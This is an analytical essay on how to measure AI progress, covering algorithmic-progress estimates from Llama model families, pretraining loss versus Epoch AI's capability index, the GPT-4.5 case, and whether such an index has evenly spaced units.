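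| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 98 times | 4.5 times | 22 times |

Cutting k by 40 percent, from 0.20 to 0.12, makes algorithmic progress look about six times as fast. With a lower k, compute accounts for less of the yearly gain, so better methods must account for more. Each unit of that gain is also equivalent to a larger multiple of compute. Both effects raise the estimate, and the exponential conversion from capability to compute magnifies them.

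Ho and colleagues' results for the three families are close to these, at 5-fold for LLaMA, 4-fold for LLaMA 2 and 20-fold for LLaMA 3.1. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, their estimates range from 1-fold (no algorithmic progress) to 50-fold. The yearly gain at fixed compute is more stable, at 0.1 to 0.5 units. The sixfold figure is therefore the least certain number in the analysis, and quoting it without its range hides that uncertainty.

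The equation also assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, which means a new technique saves the same proportion of compute on small and large models. If some techniques save more at larger scale, part of the gain attributed to algorithms depends on having more compute.

### Why distilled models are left out

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's recorded compute covers only its own final training run, not its teacher's training. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Taken at face value, those figures imply a gain in efficiency of more than thirtyfold. At k = 0.168, that would raise b by nearly 0.6 units, as much as two years of ordinary progress at fixed compute.

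Ho and colleagues therefore removed the models they knew to be distilled. They couldn't identify every one, because developers often don't disclose how they made a model, and even a leading model such as OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Training on text written by other models causes a similar problem. Putting the distilled models back let them add a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. This made little difference in this dataset, as the average k barely changed and the estimate of algorithmic progress went from 6-fold to about 5-fold a year. The effect might be larger for newer models.

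### Other estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers can avoid k by looking for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues did this in ten narrow bands of capability and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They also tracked how capability rose among models with similar compute, and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The medians are fairly close to the main results, but the method is fragile. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 240 million.

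A similar approach using the Artificial Analysis index gives a much higher figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits a trend at each score to the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. A weighted average of these trends is 60-fold a year, and their median is 16-fold. The trends measure how fast other developers can catch up with a capability that someone has already reached, which distillation makes much easier. They are a poor guide to how much new methods improve frontier models.

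*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 3.2-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. The estimate is based on falling prices for running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. These prices reflect the cost of running a model more than the cost of training it, so the agreement with other low estimates could be a coincidence.

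In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of about 10-fold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. His guess is higher than his paper's central estimate partly because he tries to include post-training, which existing studies capture poorly. He also thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the later model about a million times as efficient, which is hard to explain by the differences in their designs. Whether the gains come from data or algorithms doesn't affect the slope k, because b includes both.

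### Missing compute data

All three families in the main analysis have openly published weights, and Meta released the latest of them in July 2024. The largest model in that family scored 129 on the ECI in September 2026, when the frontier was at 162. No one outside the leading companies has a comparable slope for models that score above 129. Closed developers also release families, such as GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, but they don't publish the compute for each size, and they may have distilled the smaller versions from the larger ones.

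Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce and would like companies to publish it, along with figures for post-training compute. Without the post-training figures, nobody can calculate k for reasoning models, whose progress depends on reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments, which k does not count, even though developing a better recipe requires them.

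The 2025 split of yearly progress between training compute and better methods and data may also be out of date. Ho wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year "without much training compute growth". If that is right, methods and data accounted for more of the recent gain than the split implies, and the faster pace since reasoning models appeared is not evidence of a higher return on training compute.

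OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss over time in November, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning or on a choice of benchmarks, so it avoids some of the difficulties with an index. But a curve of loss against date, like a curve of capability against date, doesn't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. To separate them, outsiders would still need to know how much compute went into each model.

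## Does the gain per tenfold increase stay constant at larger scale?

Effective compute covers both larger training runs and better methods. If researchers calculate it with a fixed k, a chart of capability against effective compute will show the same gain per tenfold increase no matter what happens to real returns, so the chart can't be used to check whether the gain stays constant.

In the equation for a model family, C = k × ln(F) + b, researchers convert a rise in b above some starting value b₀ into a compute saving of e^((b − b₀) / k). Multiplying this by actual training compute gives effective compute, E:

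E = F × e^((b − b₀) / k)

Taking logarithms and multiplying by k gives:

k × ln(E) = k × ln(F) + b − b₀ = C − b₀

Capability therefore equals b₀ + k × ln(E), and every tenfold increase in E adds exactly 2.303 × k.

Suppose the return to actual compute suddenly halved, while everything else in the 2025 estimates stayed the same and analysts kept using k = 0.168.

| | Gain from compute (raw units a year) | Gain from better methods | Total | Growth in effective compute | Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute |
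|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 26 times | 0.39 |
| After | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 12 times | 0.39 |

The last column doesn't change. The analysts would instead conclude that algorithmic progress had slowed from 6-fold to less than 3-fold a year, and they would make the same mistake with more data of the same kind.

Independent evidence can't depend on a conversion that uses k. Researchers can compare the index scores of three or more models from one family with the models' actual training compute, since the index doesn't use compute data. Developers can rerun old training methods at larger scales to see how much compute those methods need, or track a measure that doesn't come from benchmarks, such as pretraining loss.

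### Bends within a family

Llama 3.1 includes the largest model in the three Meta families, with 405 billion parameters. If Meta trained all three Llama 3.1 sizes on the same amount of text, their training compute is proportional to their parameter counts. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Compute relative to the row above | ECI points per tenfold increase |
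|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 115.4 | 104.2 to 121.4 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 125.5 | 120.1 to 127.3 | 8.8 times | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 | 5.8 times | 5 |

Taken at face value, the gain per tenfold increase more than halves between the first step and the second. Two more tenfold increases would be forecast to add 16 points at the family's average of 8 per increase, but only about 3 in total if the gain kept shrinking at the same rate.

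The scores are too uncertain to show whether the gain per tenfold increase stays constant. Lowering the 70B model's score by 2.6 points, well within its interval, would put all three models on a straight line. If their errors are independent, the difference between the two slopes is about 6 points, with a standard error of about 8. The true standard error may be smaller, since the three scores probably share some of their errors. But a curve with one bend can fit any three points exactly, so checking it would require a fourth model.

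Llama 3 provides a partial check on the first step, from 8B to 70B. Meta released it three months before Llama 3.1, in the same two sizes. These models score 116.3 and 122.6, a gain of about 7 points per tenfold increase, compared with 11 for Llama 3.1. A fall from 7 to 5 would hardly be noticeable.

For other model families, which have more sizes, these figures give the gain from each size to the next, again in ECI points per tenfold increase in compute. They are adjusted for the extra text Meta used to train the two larger LLaMA models, and are based on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of programming models, on the same amount of text.

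| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Gain at each successive step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 15, 13, 10 |
| Llama 2 | 7, 13, 34, 70 | 27, −2, 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 32, 16, 15, 11, 9 |

The gain from a single step is weak evidence of a trend. In Llama 2, one low score, for the 34B model, produces a negative gain followed by a very large one. The Qwen2.5-Coder results are stronger evidence that the gain shrinks with scale, because it falls at every step. The first step is unreliable, since the smallest model's interval runs from 63 to 99, but the gain still falls from 16 to 9 when that step is excluded. The scores for the other sizes are also uncertain, and the results cover only one family of specialised models.

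Another reason to expect a bend here, which has little to do with scale itself, is that these families mostly add parameters while holding the training text fixed. In a common form of scaling law, reducible loss has one part that shrinks with more parameters and another that shrinks with more data. Suppose the parameter part is 0.20, the data part is 0.10, and ten times the parameters halves the parameter part. Two tenfold increases then take total reducible loss from 0.30 to 0.20 to 0.15. The first removes a third of it and the second only a quarter, because the data part stays at 0.10. If developers also increased the data so that both parts halved together, each step would remove half of the reducible loss.

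The model families give some evidence that gains shrink when developers enlarge a model without adding training data. They are much weaker evidence about scaling parameters and data together, which developers would normally want to do with ten times the compute. The apparent fall in gains could also come from the index, if a point near 125 represents a larger improvement than a point near 100.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

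A fixed k also assumes that new methods save the same share of compute at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with compute, such as mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. In Davidson's hypothetical numbers, this design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

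Such a method changes the slope. If the saving grows smoothly between those two scales, each tenfold increase in compute also raises efficiency by about 30 percent, so it is equivalent to about a thirteenfold increase under the old design. A gain of 10 ECI points per tenfold increase would become about 11. One method with a fairly large difference in savings between small and large runs therefore adds only about a tenth to the slope, but several together could add much more.

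Returns could fall under any fixed set of methods and still hold steady for the industry, if developers keep finding methods suited to the scale they have reached. Results from old model families such as LLaMA can't rule this out. The opposite is also possible, since a method that helps small models might do little for large ones.

Davidson describes a measurement that a company could make to settle this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. It then trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP, and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP to match it. At this smaller scale, the new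 methods are only 2.5 times as efficient.

Davidson wants the second figure because he asks whether AI systems could speed up AI research without additional hardware. He thinks the bias in the usual figure is probably small for that purpose, since companies likely measure efficiency every few months, before compute has grown much. For returns to scale, the comparison between the two figures is useful because a rise in efficiency from 2.5 to 3.3 while compute triples implies a slope about a quarter steeper than before.

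Even this test requires extrapolation, because the company has never trained a model with its 2025 methods at 10²⁶ FLOP and has to extend the curve for those methods beyond the data. If the real curve flattens there, the old methods would need more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the calculation would understate the advantage of the new ones. The test therefore still assumes that the old curve keeps its shape, which is a milder form of the fixed-k assumption. Davidson asks AI companies to publish such measurements.

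### The case of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of a big increase in pretraining compute, because it is a very large model without reasoning training. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used. The best evidence is an OpenAI employee's remark, quoted in a page of notes titled *GPT 4.5*, that the company treated "each major number of GPT as a 100x increment". On a logarithmic scale, half a version would then be a tenfold increase. Multiplying the Forethought essay's figure for GPT-4 by ten gives about 2×10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5. This figure is inferred from a naming convention that is only approximate, since GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3.

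| Model | Release | ECI (September 2026 data) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9 to 138.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |

GPT-4.5 scores 11.4 points above GPT-4 and probably used about ten times the compute. That gain is close to the roughly 10 points that a tenfold increase added within the Llama families. On the 2025 paper's raw scale, the gain is 0.49 units, above the family average of 0.39. These scores show no sign that the gain per tenfold increase fell sharply at the top of the range.

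However, OpenAI had two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to improve its methods, which should also have raised the score. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the whole frontier, better methods would have added about 0.58 raw units, more than GPT-4.5 gained in total. Their rate is too high for this comparison because it includes gains from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. GPT-4o scored only 2.6 points above GPT-4 after fourteen months, which suggests a lower rate. Depending on which rate is closer to the truth, the extra compute contributed anything from almost nothing to most of the 11 points.

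GPT-4.5 beat the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 3.3 points, with overlapping intervals. Anthropic hasn't published Sonnet's compute either. But in December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, probably used less than that too. If it used a quarter of GPT-4.5's compute, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase would predict a 6-point lead for GPT-4.5. The smaller actual lead may mean that returns had fallen, or simply that Anthropic had better methods or data. A comparison between two companies can't separate those explanations.

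OpenAI's o1, released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 5 points higher. Reasoning training and more compute at the time of answering added more to GPT-4o's score than extra pretraining did, which was disappointing for anyone who hoped to make progress by enlarging models. This made reasoning a better use of money at the time, but it does not show whether the next tenfold increase in pretraining raised scores less than the last. The informative comparison would have been between o1 and a version of GPT-4.5 with the same reasoning training.

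### Pretraining loss as a second measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss and proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of:

−log(probability assigned to the token that actually came next)

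The better a model predicts text, the lower its loss. Small improvements still show up in the loss long after a quiz score would have reached 100 percent. Loss does have a lower limit, because part of any text is unpredictable, but nobody outside OpenAI knows where that limit is for the company's data.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its private codebase, which the models had not seen in training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. For METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.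 Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on the fit.

This is good evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped working. It doesn't show that each tenfold increase in compute now yields seven times as much gain, or even more than before. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI then applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud, finished around March 2026, and larger training runs followed within months. On this account, the flat part of the curve came from a lack of scaling and the steep part from catching up, so neither measures the return on a fixed increase in compute. The timing fits, but gw presents the account only as a default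 hypothesis.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. Yet GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI. Almost all of that gain must have come from something other than better prediction of text.

Jared Kaplan's figures from Anthropic's December reply to OpenAI show the same thing over a shorter period. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists them with scores on an index called AECI, which are close to ECI scores but not identical.

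| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rises by 22 points while loss stays almost the same. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning produced much of that gain. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss in the table but only the third-highest index score.

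Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much open models improve in ways that loss doesn't capture. It covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base model, then predicted ECI scores from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of the progress would have occurred without any improvement in loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models.

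Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote the Forethought essay, objects that a test made of code might exaggerate the improvement in recent models, because they train more heavily on code. Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since he didn't test OpenAI's models. OpenAI's test set is also small, as the company has acknowledged.

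If a given drop in loss always produced the same gain in capability, the ECI should also have started rising faster in early 2026. According to Techkoll, METR researchers found no such change in either the ECI or METR's own capability index. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that improvement in this skill raised benchmark scores while loss stayed flat. This explanation is tentative, but most of the gain before February 2026 much more likely came from something other than falling loss. The reasoning frontier rose by about 14 ECI points a year. If all of that came from OpenAI's falling loss, a drop of 0.01 would have been worth about 6 points before February 2026 and less than 1 point afterwards.

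### From loss per year to capability per tenfold increase

To get from OpenAI's curve to a return on compute, analysts would need two further numbers:

loss per tenfold increase = loss per year ÷ tenfold increases per year

ECI points per tenfold increase = loss per tenfold increase × ECI points per unit of loss

OpenAI's curve gives only the change in loss per year. A fall of 0.156 a year would mean a fall of 0.156 per tenfold increase in compute if compute grew tenfold in that year, 0.22 if it grew fivefold, and 0.52 if it only doubled. All three figures would also include the benefit of better data and algorithms. The comparison with the ECI also shows that the points per unit of loss are not constant.

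GPT-4.5 again allows a rough check. Its loss was about 0.034 below GPT-4's, for perhaps ten times the compute. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used, each tenfold increase in compute removes 30 percent of reducible loss. The lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test must be below 0.76, because overfeed.news reports that a later model reached about that level. GPT-4 therefore had at least 0.15 of reducible loss left, and GPT-4.5 removed at most 23 percent of it. That is less than the law predicts, even though two years of better methods should also have reduced the loss.

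This result is only weak evidence of a falling return, because the compute figure is inferred and the scaling law describes different text. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces them raises the loss per token. If that happened here, GPT-4.5 improved more than the published losses suggest.

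Also, few publicly known models have been trained with much more compute than GPT-4.5. If Claude Fable 5 was one of the Claude models that used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it had at most five times the compute of GPT-4, or 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. At 10 ECI points per tenfold increase, the extra compute would account for about 7 of the 36 points between the two models. Developers made most of their recent gains without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, so a fall in returns above that level could have gone unnoticed.

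## Are the units of a stitched index real units?

In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 16 ECI points to 9 as the models grew. That is a falling return only if a point near 118 represents as much improvement as a point near 105. The same condition applies to every comparison of gains in ECI points or raw units.

Measurement theory classifies scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race, which don't show how far apart the runners were. On an interval scale, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or minutes,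 also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful on it.

The ECI can't be a ratio scale, because Epoch AI chose its zero. For returns to scale, the important question is whether it is an interval scale, because "each tenfold increase adds the same amount" is a claim about equal differences, which is neither true nor false on an ordinal scale.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, and that the ECI's spacing comes from an assumption in its statistical model. He distinguishes the link between a score and the trait the test measures from the link between that trait and what people care about. Loose links are enough to preserve order, so someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four. But to conclude that they are 50 percent better, both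 links would have to be almost as strict as a physical law.

### How the link function sets the spacing

Statisticians call the curve that converts capability into an expected score a link function. Used in reverse, it converts a difference in scores into a difference in capability. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent counts as 1 unit of capability, a rise from 50 to 88 percent as 2 units, and a rise from 88 to 98 percent as about 2 units.

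The distances depend on which curve is fitted. On the cut-off straight line that Ho and colleagues also fitted, the step from 88 to 98 percent is only about a quarter as long as the step from 50 to 88. The scores give little reason to prefer either curve, because both fit almost equally well. R² (the share of variation explained) is 0.868 for the line and 0.864 for the logistic curve, while AIC is slightly better for the logistic curve, at −6,490 against −6,472.

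When a fit covers many benchmarks, the choice of curve matters less than this example suggests, because a model near the ceiling of one test is often in the middle of another. Lewis calls this part of the problem relatively minor. A different curve might change the gap between two neighbouring models, but the broad picture would stay much the same. He finds that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. Ranks would still be a poor measure of progress. If a company split one large improvement into a hundred small releases, progress measured by rank would appear to surge.

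His more serious objection is to the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can't fix the spacing at all. To see why, take the logistic model with a slope of 1 and replace capability C with a new number, H = e^C. If K = e^D, the formula becomes:

expected score = H / (H + K)

The C and H axes predict exactly the same scores, so no further benchmark results could show which is right. But models at 1, 2 and 3 on C are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on H, so steady progress on C is exponential progress on H. The case for C is that all the benchmarks' curves have the same shape on it, shifted or stretched, whereas on H benchmarks with different slopes have curves of different shapes. This is a reason to prefer C only if there is some reason to expect real benchmarks to share one shape.

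Even with the assumption, the spacing is less fixed than it seems, because each benchmark also has its own slope. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the non-reasoning frontier rose by 6 points a year and ended near 137, while the reasoning frontier started there and rose by 14 points a year. If we halve every distance above 137, the reasoning frontier rises by only 7 points a year, and the speed-up almost disappears. The predicted scores on a benchmark that separates models only above 137 stay the same if we also double its slope.

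Only benchmarks that straddle 137 can provide evidence against the altered scale. WeirdML is one. Its expected score rises from 20 to 80 percent between about 128 and 163 in the November 2026 version of the index. After the halving, a single logistic curve can still match WeirdML's old expected scores to within about 6 percentage points at every level from 120 to 174. The 2025 fit typically missed individual scores by about 10 points. With enough models, a consistent error of 6 points would be detectable, but it would be evidence against the altered scale only if WeirdML's true curve were known to be logistic to within that margin. It would therefore be hard to use the scores to rule out that the distances above 137 are too large, though the example doesn't show that they are.

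### Stricter and looser models

One response is to make the statistical model stricter. The Rasch model is a form of item response theory in which every question has the same slope:

odds of a correct answer = e^(C − D)

If one AI model is 1 unit above another, its odds of answering correctly are about 2.7 times as high on every question, easy or hard, so the unit means the same thing throughout the test. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with a 400-point lead giving ten-to-one odds against any opponent.

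The ECI doesn't have this property, because its slopes vary across benchmarks. A gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Researchers could in principle choose benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and fit a Rasch model to them, though Lewis expects this would be hard. He accepts that the result would be an interval scale, but only for the ability to answer benchmark questions.

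Skill at chess is very nearly the same thing as winning games, whereas skill at programming differs from winning programming contests. A model that beats another in 99.9 percent of contests has odds of winning of about a thousand to one, but it does not follow that it is a thousand times better at programming. A scale based on answering questions could stretch or compress differences in the underlying skill in any way that keeps the models in the same order.

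A Rasch scale wouldn't settle whether returns to compute are constant or growing, even for answering test questions. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer, it multiplies the odds by the same factor. Returns are then constant when measured in log-odds but growing when measured in odds, and the Rasch model is equally consistent with either scale.

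Mokken scaling takes the opposite approach and assumes less. It drops the common curve and requires only that a more capable model never be expected to score lower, so each benchmark can have a rising curve of any shape. This assumption is much easier to believe, but the results only rank the models and don't measure the distances between them.

In the earlier example, Model X took only the easy test, Model Y took only the hard one, and Model A took both. Using A's results to link the tests, the logistic model put Y 6 units above X. Mokken scaling gives only the order, with X below A and A below Y, so the size of the gap is lost.

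Sometimes the scores alone don't even show which of two models is stronger. Suppose X had scored 95 percent on the easy test and Y 30 percent on the hard one. Both would be better than A, which scored 88 and 12 percent, but without a common curve we couldn't tell whether X or Y was stronger. The logistic model would put Y ahead by about 0.2 units, but that ranking would depend entirely on the shape of the curve.

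### The same trouble in schools

Education researchers met this problem when they tried to measure children's progress over many years. A test for seven-year-olds is no use for fifteen-year-olds, so researchers stitch together tests of increasing difficulty, a practice called vertical scaling. Lewis considers it the closest human equivalent of the ECI. Some methods compress the scale and others expand it, so the same pupils may seem to slow down or speed up as they move through school, depending on the method. Researchers have little evidence for choosing between the methods.

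School testers also have much better data. A large test bank may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people, while Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI. AI data could eventually become better than human data. As *General capability* points out, an AI model doesn't get tired and researchers can reset it, so they could give the same model as many tests as they liked. More data would make the fitted curves more precise and expose benchmarks that don't fit the common shape, but it would not show whether equal distances on the index are equal amounts of capability.

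Thermometry is a more hopeful precedent. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates as they warm, so early thermometers that used different liquids differed in the spacing of their degrees. Physicists gradually resolved this by improving their theories and instruments together. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability, and their measures differ from one another far more than mercury and alcohol thermometers did.

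### Epoch AI's position

Epoch AI says in its FAQ for the index that the ECI scale is linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It therefore treats a change in a trend's slope as a change in the speed of progress, but accepts that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

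The last concession removes much of the disagreement between Lewis and Epoch AI. They still differ over whether the index is linear in some general capability behind the scores, but Lewis doesn't deny that it is linear in its own units, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that its points are units of economic value or research ability.

The published documentation offers little support for treating ECI points as evenly spaced units of capability. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI converts its raw scale to ECI points linearly, which preserves the spacing produced by the logistic curve. The November 2026 revision kept that curve, so its credible intervals can't show whether the spacing is even.

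"Impressive" is also hard to test. In Epoch AI's fit to models up to September 2025, these three models are roughly 10 points apart:

| Model | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140.5 | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

The first jump took models from failing nearly all of a school mathematics contest to solving most of it. The second brought a smaller gain on the contest and a larger one on research-level mathematics. The two jumps are nearly equal on the index because of its fitted slopes and difficulties. A teacher might find the first more impressive and a mathematician the second, and no measurement would show either to be wrong.

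Epoch AI has a better case on changes of slope, at least sudden ones. Suppose a frontier moving at 6 points a year abruptly starts moving at 14. The models just before and just after the change are at almost the same level, so any smooth rescaling multiplies both speeds by nearly the same factor and barely changes their ratio. Only a scale with its own kink at that level, like the one with halved distances, could hide the change. But a smooth rescaling can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. The data on 2024 don't clearly show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

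### One set of results on three axes

Time horizons have what the ECI lacks, a unit from outside the benchmarks. A minute of skilled human work is the same length for a weak model and a strong one, and zero minutes is a true zero. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for a formula to convert their index into time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested and kept the rest to check it:

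time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is the capability in the 2025 paper's raw units, and the horizon is in minutes. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. The formula's R² was 0.85, so the index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Single benchmarks usually had a lower R². It was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, and the median over 18 benchmarks was 0.62.

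Within the Llama families, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 raw units on average. The formula turns this into a multiple of the time horizon:

exp(3.69 × 0.39) ≈ 4.2

The next table shows a hypothetical model family that starts at GPT-4's level and gains exactly 0.39 units at each step. The last column is for an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 4 per raw unit, somewhat shallower than ARC-AGI's.

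| Training compute | Index (gain) | Time horizon (gain) | Benchmark score (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.60 | 4 min | 50% |
| 10× | 1.99 (+0.39) | 16 min (+12) | 83% (+33) |
| 100× | 2.38 (+0.39) | 67 min (+51) | 96% (+13) |
| 1,000× | 2.77 (+0.39) | 282 min (+215) | 99% (+3) |

With each tenfold increase in compute, the index rises by the same amount, the horizon rises by four times as much as it did the previous time, and the benchmark score rises by a quickly shrinking amount. The same models rank in the same order in all three columns.

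The multiple of 4.2 is uncertain, since the lowest of the three Llama slopes would give 2.8 and the highest 5.5. The contrast between the columns doesn't depend on the exact multiple, because any constant gain on the index becomes a constant multiple of the time horizon. The formula may not hold far beyond the models of 2025, though a later pair is consistent with it. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a ratio of about 2.5. The two models are 5 ECI points apart in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and the formula predicts a ratio of about 2.2 for that gap.

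Lewis argues that measuring capability in minutes leads to absurd results, even though minutes are real units. Opus 4.5 reached 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 added another 426, so by this measure one minor update was a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI. The result depends partly on the success rate chosen. If the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time, the same update equals about 40 percent of all earlier progress.

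Lewis also suggests why measuring in minutes might exaggerate differences in capability. The time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty for that person. He could recall a multiplication table much faster than a child could work it out, but a hard mathematics exam question might take him weeks and a doctoral student an hour. Few people would say that the abilities in each pair differ by the same factor as the times. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon measures capability better, and it rises roughly in line with the ECI.

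The argument is reasonable but not decisive. Lewis allows that human intuition might compress differences, much as hearing compresses differences in loudness, and that time might be the proper measure. An employer who pays by the hour, for example, has good reason to measure tasks by time. The agreement between the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon doesn't settle the matter, because METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length and the two scales therefore share an assumption about the shape of the curve.

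In its April 2026 report on acceleration, Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon so that progress would be approximately linear. This is a sensible way to look for departures from a trend, but a straight line is not evidence that capability has grown at a constant rate if researchers chose the axis because progress looks straight on it. Exponential growth in the logarithm would be double-exponential growth in minutes.

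### What survives a change of scale

Some findings, such as rankings and the probability that one model is more capable than another, stay the same on any rescaling of a finished index that keeps the models in the same order. Fitting a new index with a different curve could still reorder models with similar scores, especially if they have few tests in common.

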